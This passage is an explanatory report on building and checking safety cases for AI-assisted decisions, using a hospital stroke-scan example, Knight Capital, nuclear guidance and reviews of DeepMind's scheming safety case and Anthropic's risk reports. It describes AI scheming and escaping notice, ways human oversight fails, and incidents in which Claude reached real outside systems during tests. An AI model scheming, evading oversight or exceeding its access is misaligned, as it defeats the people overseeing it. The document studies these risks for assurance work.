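That leaves 10 minutes to spare. But if the request for the antidote waits 15 minutes in the pharmacy's queue, the total rises to 65 minutes and the patient suffers the damage, even though everybody worked as fast as before. Authors easily forget queues because nobody is working on the request while it waits. They can also start the clock too late. A hospital that timed its staff from the alarm would record 45 minutes and think it had 15 to spare.

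American nuclear plants have faced a similar problem. In the early 1990s, problems emerged with Thermo-Lag, a material many plants used to protect electrical cables from fire. Some plants never replaced it and instead relied, without the regulator's approval, on workers who would go out during a fire and operate equipment by hand. The regulator, the NRC, recognised that people might be an acceptable substitute for a fire barrier, but wanted proof. Its 2007 guidance compares the time available with the time workers need to diagnose the problem and act.

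The guidance also distinguishes "feasible" actions, which a crew has shown it can finish in time, from "reliable" ones, which different crews can do dependably under varying conditions. The hospital's 50-minute response is feasible at best, since a single locked medicine cupboard could use up the spare 10 minutes.

The NRC wants extra time to cover whatever a demonstration leaves out before it counts an action as reliable. Its examples include locked doors, smoke, stiff valve wheels and people who are uncomfortable in breathing masks. One exercise suggested that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover these uncertainties, though the NRC does not require it. By that rule of thumb, the hospital would need 100 minutes, but it has only 60.

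### Why the slowest cases matter

Suppose the hospital rehearses this emergency ten times. Nine responses take 45 minutes and one takes 95. One patient in ten would have suffered permanent damage, even though the average response time of 50 minutes looks fine. The time to harm also varies. A frail patient might have only 40 minutes, and all ten responses would have been too slow for that patient.

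The author should therefore compare a slow response with fast harm. The response should be the slowest that could credibly happen, such as when two emergencies occur at once on a night with one doctor, but need not assume every imaginable disaster together. Timing each step separately can miss such cases, because a busy night delays the nurse, the doctor and the pharmacy together, making slow steps coincide more often than they would by chance.

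A few successful rehearsals don't rule out slow responses either. By the same arithmetic as for planted errors, the hospital would need 29 responses in a row within the time limit to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten is too slow. The NRC says its own pass-or-fail method may not work at all for complicated actions when people have only tens of minutes, and they have less time than that for many AI-assisted decisions.

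### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff couldn't stop a program in time. The program was ordinary trading software, not AI, but few failures to stop a machine have such a detailed public record. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened that morning and what led up to it.

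Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

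At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders.

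The technology team searched for the fault while the software went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which spread the fault by activating Power Peg on those servers as well.

Stopping the orders took about 45 minutes. By then the software had turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced more than 4 million trades. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for every minute the software ran.

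Knight's first warning came 89 minutes before the first bad trade, which was early enough, but staff didn't notice it in time. After 9:30, they tried to understand the fault before stopping the software. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have removed "time to understand" from the time budget. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to guide staff through such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Because Knight's trading made up around a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, an engineer would have wanted to know in advance that she was allowed to disconnect the software.

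If Knight had run a drill, feeding false orders into a copy of the system and timing the response, it would very likely have learned that nobody read the emails, that the monitoring tool didn't show the limits and that nobody knew when to disconnect. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if this software malfunctioned. A drill might still have missed the forgotten server, because people rehearse the failures they can think of. But staff who had practised disconnecting could have limited the loss without knowing about the server.

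### Limits that work faster than people

A person can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. The nuclear industry has long accepted that some actions are needed too quickly for people to perform them. GlobalSpec's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes a standard for deciding when an operator may perform a safety action and when the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. Designers of AI systems can use several kinds of limit that don't depend on how fast a person reacts.

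An automatic cut-out stops the system when it crosses a threshold. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second that morning, reaching about $6.65 billion. At that rate, a cut-out tied to the account's $2 million limit would have acted within about a second. But the account held other trades too, so the cut-out might also have halted trading on ordinary days, and Knight would have had to find a threshold that seldom tripped by mistake. The firm knew how to build a cut-out, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

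A cap on volume limits how much the system can do before a person has to approve more. For example, a hospital could let its software clear at most 20 scans before a doctor checks a sample. A faulty update could then mislabel at most 20 scans before someone looked.

Staged release exposes a few people or machines to a change before everyone else. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If the update had first gone to one in a thousand of those machines and been stopped there, 8,500 would have crashed. But staged release tests a new function only if the function is used during the early stages. Knight Capital installed its code in stages over several days, but the trading programme that needed the code didn't begin until 1 August 2012.

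A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to change their minds. PocketOS could have restored its database that afternoon if its cloud provider had kept deleted data for a day before erasing it. Delays are harder to use in medicine, because holding every urgent drug order for ten minutes would hurt the patients whose orders were correct.

People disagree about whether such limits count as human control. One argument that they do is that a person chose the limit, probably with more time and better information than anyone has during an emergency. TS 8200 would also allow them to count, since it defines a controller as an authorised human or "another external agent" and does not specify which should be in charge. A hospital that refused to count automatic limits as human control might leave a tired doctor to do something that a machine does better.

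The argument against automatic limits is that they don't check whether a decision is right. A cap of 20 scans doesn't show whether the software read the third one correctly, and it wouldn't help a patient whose bleed the software missed. If someone set the threshold badly years ago, the system may run for a long time without anyone exercising judgement. Someone writing a safety case could also add automatic limits until the claim that people remain in control was true even with no staff present.

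Asking whether a limit would still work if the building were empty should settle most cases. A cut-out would still stop the software, so the safety case should credit it as an engineering safeguard. A delay would achieve nothing, because it works only if someone uses the time to check what the system is doing. Staged release would also achieve nothing, unless the system halts automatically when the first stage goes wrong. These limits support a claim of human control to the extent that people demonstrably use the time they provide.

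After an automatic cut-out trips, people still have to find out why, repair the damage and decide when to restart. Whoever writes the safety case can count this work as human control if they have evidence that staff can do it. But they should not claim a higher detection rate because of an automatic limit.

### Running a drill

A drill tests these abilities together. As with the detection rate, the hospital should write down beforehand what would count as a pass. For the stroke software, the criteria might be these:

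- Somebody stops the software within 10 minutes of the first wrong label.
- While it is off, no scan waits more than 20 minutes for a doctor.
- By the end of the shift, staff have found all 12 fictional patients whose scans the fault affected.
- Nobody restarts the software until a named person has confirmed the repair.

As with planted errors, staff shouldn't know when a drill is coming. The tester picks the shift at random, much as the NRC wants a randomly selected crew, and runs the drill with the lowest staffing the hospital allows. The NRC also wants the people who take the emergency actions to have no competing duties, such as fighting the fire. In the hospital, the doctor who has to switch off the software shouldn't also be the only one treating the patient.

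The drill should begin with a fault that is harder to notice than a crash, such as software that starts labelling every thin bleed "no bleeding" but otherwise looks normal. The tester records when the first wrong label appears, when someone notices it, when they understand the problem, when they decide what to do and when the software stops. Recording these times separately shows where to spend money. For example, a better alarm won't help if a doctor notices the fault in two minutes but then spends 15 looking for someone with permission to act.

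The hospital then has to work without the AI for long enough to show whether a backlog builds up. Suppose 12 scans arrive every hour and the doctors can read 10 without the software. After one hour, two scans are waiting and a new one waits 12 minutes, which meets the 20-minute limit. After two hours a new scan waits 24 minutes, and after six hours it waits 72. This fallback would pass a one-hour drill but fail in the second hour. Doctors who have come to rely on the software may also read more slowly than they used to, so their speed without it has to be measured again.

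If the staff fail, the plant can, under the NRC's guidance, change the action, for example by storing equipment where workers will need it or assigning more people, and then demonstrate it again. If that doesn't work, it should use another means of protection, such as fire barriers with automatic suppression. Repeating the drill without changing the action proves little, because a crew that succeeds only half the time has a seven in eight chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The safety case should therefore report every attempt.

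Drills need the same precautions as planted errors, and the planners also have to remove every trace of the exercise afterwards. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with test data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a check of the test data to its checklist, but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

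## Deciding which evidence is independent

Evidence is independent when its possible errors do not share a cause with those of the system, its developer or the other evidence. The hospital now has a detection rate from its planted errors, the times from its drills, and the supplier's figure for how often the software misses a bleed. If the same radiologist picked the test scans, labelled the supplier's scans and wrote the drill script, three good results would be less convincing together than they appear, because whatever she tends to overlook could have distorted all of them.

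### What a supplier may mean by "independent"

A supplier that calls its evidence independent may have any of four things in mind.

| What is independent | What to ask | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assessor | Who pays and appoints the assessor? | The supplier hires the auditor and need not hire her again |
| The data | Who collected the cases and decided the right answers? | The auditor uses the supplier's own test scans |
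| The method | Does the second check work in a different way? | Both checks compare the software's label with one radiologist's reading |
| The causes of error | Could one weakness make both results wrong? | A thin bleed escapes the software, the doctor and the person who labelled the test |

Suppose the supplier tests its software on archived scans and reports that it misses 8% of bleeds. The hospital asks for independent confirmation, so the supplier hires an audit firm. The firm runs the same software on the same scans, compares the output with the same reference answers and also gets 8%. This shows that the supplier did not invent the figure or miscalculate it. But if the reference answers are wrong, both results are wrong in the same way. Only the assessor is independent, and not completely, because the supplier chose and paid the firm.

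IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, sorts safety functions into four levels and sets how independent the assessor must be at each. Among functions that rarely have to act, one at level 1 may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and one at level 4 no more than one time in 10,000. Level 1 requires only an independent person, who can be a colleague from the same department who took no part in the work. Level 2 requires an independent person or a separate department, level 3 a separate department or organisation, and level 4 a separate organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option applies to new or complex designs.

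A hospital could sensibly borrow this idea, for example by letting a colleague assess the program that books appointments but requiring an outside organisation to assess the stroke software. But the grades measure only how separate the assessor is from the people who did the work, so the audit firm that reran the supplier's test could meet the strictest grade.

### Why two good checks miss the same bleeds

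Shared weaknesses can cause serious harm even when both checks look good on average. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 bleeds a year in the invented hospital are easy to see and 100 are hard. The software and the doctors both do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones.

| Bleeds | Number | Software misses | Doctors miss | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 900 | 18 (2%) | 27 (3%) | 0.5 |
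| Hard | 100 | 62 (62%) | 38 (38%) | 23.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 65 (6.5%) | 24 |

Somebody who knew only the overall miss rates, and assumed that the errors were unrelated, would multiply them:

0.08 × 0.065 = 0.0052, or about 5 bleeds in 1,000

The correct calculation treats each group separately and then adds the results:

(0.9 × 0.02 × 0.03) + (0.1 × 0.62 × 0.38) = 0.0241, or about 24 bleeds in 1,000

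Nearly five times as many bleeds get past both checks as the simple calculation predicts. The other 19 come from the gap between each checker's performance on easy and hard bleeds. The software's gap is 60 percentage points and the doctors' is 35:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.0189, or about 19 bleeds in 1,000

If either gap were zero, the extra misses would disappear. A check that misses more bleeds overall can therefore catch more of the ones the software misses. Suppose a blood test misses 20% of bleeds, whether or not they are easy to see on a scan. It is three times as likely as a doctor to miss a bleed, but used alongside the software it would leave only 16 undetected instead of 24. Adding a second doctor with the same weaknesses as the first would help less than her 6.5% miss rate suggests. At that rate she would miss one or two of the 24 bleeds that got past the software and the first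 doctor, but she would actually miss about 9.

The safety case should use the rate at which doctors catch bleeds that the software misses. Doctors find 93.5% of all bleeds, but only 56 of the 80 that the software misses, or about 70%. A tester who planted ordinary bleeds, nine in ten of them easy, would measure the higher rate and overstate how well doctors catch the software's errors. The planted scans should come from the software's real misses, of which 78% are hard. Even the 70% rate leaves the hospital no margin, because the safety case claims that doctors catch at least 70% of these misses and the calculation leaves out automation bias. If a "no bleeding" label makes doctors less careful, they will miss more than 24 of the 80 bleeds, and the claim will be false.

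The same weakness can corrupt the test of the software. If one of these doctors decides which archived scans show bleeding, she will mark 65 of the 1,000 bleeds as clear. The software misses 24 of those 65, which the test counts as correct answers, and finds the other 41, which the test counts as false alarms. It also misses 56 of the 935 bleeds she labeled correctly, so its measured miss rate is 6%, when the true rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. An auditor who reran the test using the same labels would get 6% again.

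Later scans, operations and post-mortems would provide better answers than doctors' readings of the first image, since they don't depend on those readings. They also have gaps, because a patient with a small bleed may recover and never have another scan. But those gaps have a different cause, so comparing the later evidence with the readings could reveal errors in both.

### Using one AI to check another

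A hospital that is short of radiologists might buy a second program to check the first. If the second program had the same miss rates on easy and hard bleeds, it would miss about 39 of the first one's 80 errors. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give about 6. Even 39 may be too low, because the second program may be more likely to miss a hard bleed if the first one missed it. If both companies trained their software on the same public scans with the same wrong labels, the programs might miss nearly all the same bleeds.

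AI systems from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and makers differed. These models answered questions rather than reading scans, so the 60% figure does not apply to the stroke software. But the findings do mean that a supplier offering a second AI as a safeguard should have to show how often it catches the first one's mistakes.

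AI developers face the same problem when they use their models to examine safety evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had entered real outside systems, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for an outside evaluator, so preparing for outside scrutiny exposed the gap before the evaluator had examined anything.

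Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Starting with a different method was an improvement, but finding all four known incidents is still weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones. By the arithmetic for planted errors, finding four out of four supports only the claim that the search misses fewer than about 53% of such incidents. The four also happened in tests that one partner had built, so they hardly count as separate trials.

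Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk that its models act against human intentions. An objection from Claude would be worth following up because people can check it. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, because a fault that made the assessment wrong could also make Claude's review wrong.

### Arguments with several legs

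Safety engineers call each separate line of support for a claim a "leg". Britain's nuclear regulator expects two legs for computer-based safety systems: evidence that the makers built the system well, and independent checks on the finished product. The hope is that if one leg fails, the other will still support the claim.

How much a second leg adds depends on what the two have in common. Suppose a test of planted errors and a study of old records would each, on its own, leave a reviewer with 10% doubt that doctors catch enough of the software's misses. If the doubts were unrelated, the chance that both legs were wrong would be 1%. But if half of each doubt comes from the worry that the expert who labelled both sets of scans was wrong, that shared 5% remains, and the combined doubt is about 5.3%. Ten more studies with the same expert's labels could not bring it below 5%, but having a second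 expert label the scans might.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed this problem mathematically for an idealised safety system, with one leg based on testing and the other on verifying the software. In one plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt to a third of what remained after the first. They also found that an entirely favourable second leg can reduce confidence in the claim. They took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

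A good test result can cast doubt on an assumption behind the evidence. For example, suppose doctors catch all 100 errors planted in a set of scans. Even doctors who catch 97% of errors would get a perfect score only about 5% of the time, whereas doctors who had seen the list of planted errors would get one every time. A reviewer who began with a 5% suspicion that the list had leaked should now put the chance at slightly over half. If the hospital used the same list in an earlier study, she should also trust that study less.

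A safety case should therefore name the assumptions that its lines of evidence share, such as the reliability of the people who labelled the scans. For human control, a strong pair might be a planted-error test on the hospital's own wards and a follow-up of patients whom the software had cleared. The test could mislead because the planted scans were too easy, and the follow-up because some patients later went to another hospital. It is hard to think of one mistake that would undermine both.

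### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outside reviewers can also test the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Google DeepMind published a safety case about "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was very good at escaping notice and sufficiently aware of its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly in tests of these abilities, so the company concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

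Six outside reviewers examined this argument and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months between them. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

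They used Assurance 2.0, the stricter descendant of Claims-Arguments-Evidence. Its aim is to reach a point where no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion, so most of the work consists of looking for doubts:

1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns before hearing anyone else's.
2. The team checked what the case covered, what decision it supported and whether the argument was logically valid. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and then criticised each other's work.
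3. The team worked out for itself how the model might contribute to severe harm, so that it could compare the result with DeepMind's analysis.
4. Two members weighed the test results by asking whether each was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.
5. The team wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the system.

Working alone at the start helps keep reviewers' judgments independent. If six people discuss a document before reading it, their six reviews may contain only one independent opinion. Working alone first also proved efficient, because the first reading turned up many of the problems that the later analysis developed.

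The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They declined to combine the results into a single probability, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. The tests of the model's ability to escape notice were also less independent than a count of them would imply. The two people who weighed the evidence said the exercise had deepened their understanding, but its output was not directly useful.

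Much of the information the reviewers expected was missing. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It was unclear whether the "AI model" included the tools and memory that people might attach to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers had no full hazard analysis, no estimate of the remaining risk and no description of how oversight worked in practice. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case for its release decision or had written it as research.

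A hospital buying stroke software could use this as a checklist. If the supplier won't say which version of the software it tested, on which scanners, and with what kind of doctors, an outside reviewer can't judge whether the results apply to the hospital.

One counter-case challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. The company had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, and would similarly restrain an AI. The reviewers found no worked examples or case studies behind this premise, only a short analogy. They argued that AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can realistically check, and that the people checking are prone to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. Copies of a model also tend to fail together. If each of 1,000 employees has a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake,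 about one of them will make it. If 1,000 copies of a model meet the same situation, they may all make the mistake at once, and oversight that copes well with one mistake at a time may fail completely.

Another counter-case was against relying on product tests alone. A test shows how a model behaved on the day, but makers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices must also show that they have sound processes and a competent organisation. The hospital needs the same evidence, because a good detection rate in June does not show that anyone will test the next version or that managers will act on a bad result. A further counter-case was that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

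The main text of the review contains no reply from DeepMind. The company could fairly object that the reviewers judged its safety case by the standard for deciding whether to use a system, when it may have been a piece of research. The reviewers praised the safety case's clarity and openness, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind. That answers any charge of carelessness, but anyone who wanted to rely on the safety case for a real decision would still need the missing information.

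The review used independent assessors and an independent method, but all the test results came from DeepMind. The reviewers could find bad reasoning, but they ran no tests of the model that might have exposed a wrong result. Their conclusion that Assurance 2.0 worked well also needs outside support, because Robin Bloomfield helped create the method and design the review. Having a second team assess the same safety case with a different method would be a fairer test.

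### What METR could see and publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument from February that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An assessor without separate data could have found the same faults, but would not have known whether the model was dangerous.

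The terms of these reviews have varied widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its draft with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But when a company can veto publication, readers can't tell whether it has blocked other reviews.

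Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in evaluators, including expertise and owning no shares in Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which METR used to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

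Seeing the private evidence made a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Both versions may be accurate, but someone who read only the public one would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold.

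Critics doubt that access makes METR independent enough. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to stand aside. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since METR has publicly shown where Anthropic's evidence fell short.

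It would help if someone other than the company's managers chose the reviewer. Anthropic has a trust, separate from its management, that elects most of its board. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust has the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not used it.

### What Britain could provide

Britain hopes to build an industry of outside assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. It projects that the market will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. But third-party firms, which could assess other organisations' systems, make up a relatively small part of the market and face many barriers. An £11 million fund is meant to support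 new assurance technology.

Outside assessors also need access to the models. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, has no legal power to demand it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. It depends on the developers, and evidently on a foreign government, for access, though not on the developers for money.

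The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to change this. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ. A correct assessment by a completely independent assessor may therefore still be ignored.

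Twelve days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A hospital could not enforce this proposal against its supplier. In April, when asked about compulsory independent assessments, a minister had said that Britain wanted most AI regulated where people use it, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. For stroke software, that means the hospital, which often knows least about how the supplier tested the product. Until the law changes, the hospital's best chance of getting the supplier's data is to require it in the contract.

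### Cost, secrecy and too few assessors

Independent review is expensive. The DeepMind team spent four person-months on one round of criticism of a published document, without testing the model. A small hospital could not pay for that every time its software changed. But not every product needs the same scrutiny, and twenty hospitals could share the cost of a set of carefully labelled scans. Sharing creates a risk of common-cause failure, because one wrong label would mislead all twenty, so each hospital should add some cases of its own.

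Developers also have legitimate secrets. Detailed evidence might help competitors or people who want to misuse a model, and hospitals have to protect patients' records. The DeepMind reviewers accept that companies may restrict such material, but want developers to state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. This is a reasonable compromise, but the public has to trust the reviewer's word, so it matters more who appoints the reviewer. Secrecy can also help an assessor. A supplier that has seen the test scans can tune its software to them, so the hospital should keep its own set private.

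The shortage of assessors is harder to fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the national accreditation service could certify firms that meet requirements drawn up with the institute's help. They also hope that Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models, will become the industry standard, which would make it cheaper for new firms to start. But if every firm used Inspect, a fault in it could give them all the same wrong answer, and nobody could detect the fault from an accreditation certificate. At least one assessor should use different tools for the most serious decisions.

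Outsiders may be independent but know too little to judge a complicated system, as would someone who doesn't know radiology. The hospital can borrow a radiologist from another hospital, who would know what a thin bleed looks like and have no reason to want the host hospital to pass. She can choose and label the planted scans, and the hospital can check her labels against what later happened to the patients.

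## Keeping the case true as the AI and its users change

A safety case that was right in January can be wrong by June, even if nobody at the hospital has made a mistake. Its evidence came from particular doctors using one version of the software at a certain workload, and all of that can change while the document stays the same. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that even a well-constructed case "degrades silently" if nobody has defined how to keep it valid.

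### What can make a sound case lapse

Six kinds of change could undermine the stroke hospital's claim that its doctors catch at least 70% of the dangerous bleeds its software misses. The triggers below are invented, and another hospital might choose different ones.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | Observable sign | Trigger for a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | The new version may miss different bleeds | A new version number in the log | Any update, before it goes live |
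| New kinds of input | Nobody has tested the software or the doctors on them | Scans from a new scanner, or a shift in patients' ages | The first scan from an untested scanner, or a 10% shift in the mix of patients |
| Heavier workload | Doctors have less time for each scan | Scans per doctor per hour | More than ten an hour for over a week |
| Staff turnover | The doctors who took the test have left | Share of current doctors who have faced planted errors | The share falls below three-quarters |
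| Growing trust | Doctors check the software less carefully | Time spent on scans labelled "no bleeding" | The typical time falls by a quarter |
| Fading skill | Doctors find fewer bleeds by themselves | Results on scans read without the software | Results fall below what the plan for working without the software assumes |

A hospital is more likely to overlook a change in its patients than a new scanner. If a neighbouring hospital closes its stroke unit, older and sicker patients may start to arrive, but their scans will come from the same machine as before. The problem is worse for armies, because an enemy can change its vehicles and camouflage on purpose.

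The effect of turnover can also go unnoticed. Suppose four of the hospital's twelve doctors are replaced. The eight who remain still catch 70% of the software's misses, but the four newcomers catch only 40%. If they all read the same number of scans, the department's rate is now 60%, but the old test results don't reflect the change.

The DeepMind reviewers describe how a team might start by giving an AI minor tasks, see it do them well, then allow it more freedom and check it less. Each step looks sensible given the AI's record, but the team may end up unable to recognise when something has gone wrong. The reviewers present this as a plausible route to harm but did not measure it. A hospital can look for early signs of it in how long doctors spend reading, although they may also read faster with practice. A drop in reading time therefore justifies planting more errors, but not withdrawing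 the claim.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

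*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 unaided procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the 648 afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

The review notes that procedures were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the season, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. For example, if the centres tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have growths, the unaided procedures would find fewer. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution about the finding, though it accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

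A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
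| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after the AI differed significantly from those before it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients where they mattered. But the trial could have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the drop in Poland. Two of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 procedures each in the last phase. By then, the inexperienced doctors had also gained up to two years of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

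Pedersen and colleagues explain how both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill might appear during use and fade afterwards. If a hospital's software fails one night, its doctors are in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they were using it the day before. They have to read scans without it immediately, so skill that might return in a few months would not help them.

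Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, although that study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary learning to offset a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six trainees, found better later results among those who had learned with AI. None of these studies tested whether doctors catch an AI's errors, and none involved head scans. The evidence is too uncertain for a safety case to assume that doctors lose skill, but the loss is plausible enough to measure.

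Measuring how well doctors read scans without the software takes a lot of cases. If the stroke hospital read one scan in twenty without it, those scans would include only about 50 bleeds a year, too few to reveal a drop of six points. So the hospital should also have its doctors read archived scans with known answers.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI pairs a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and somebody has to act.

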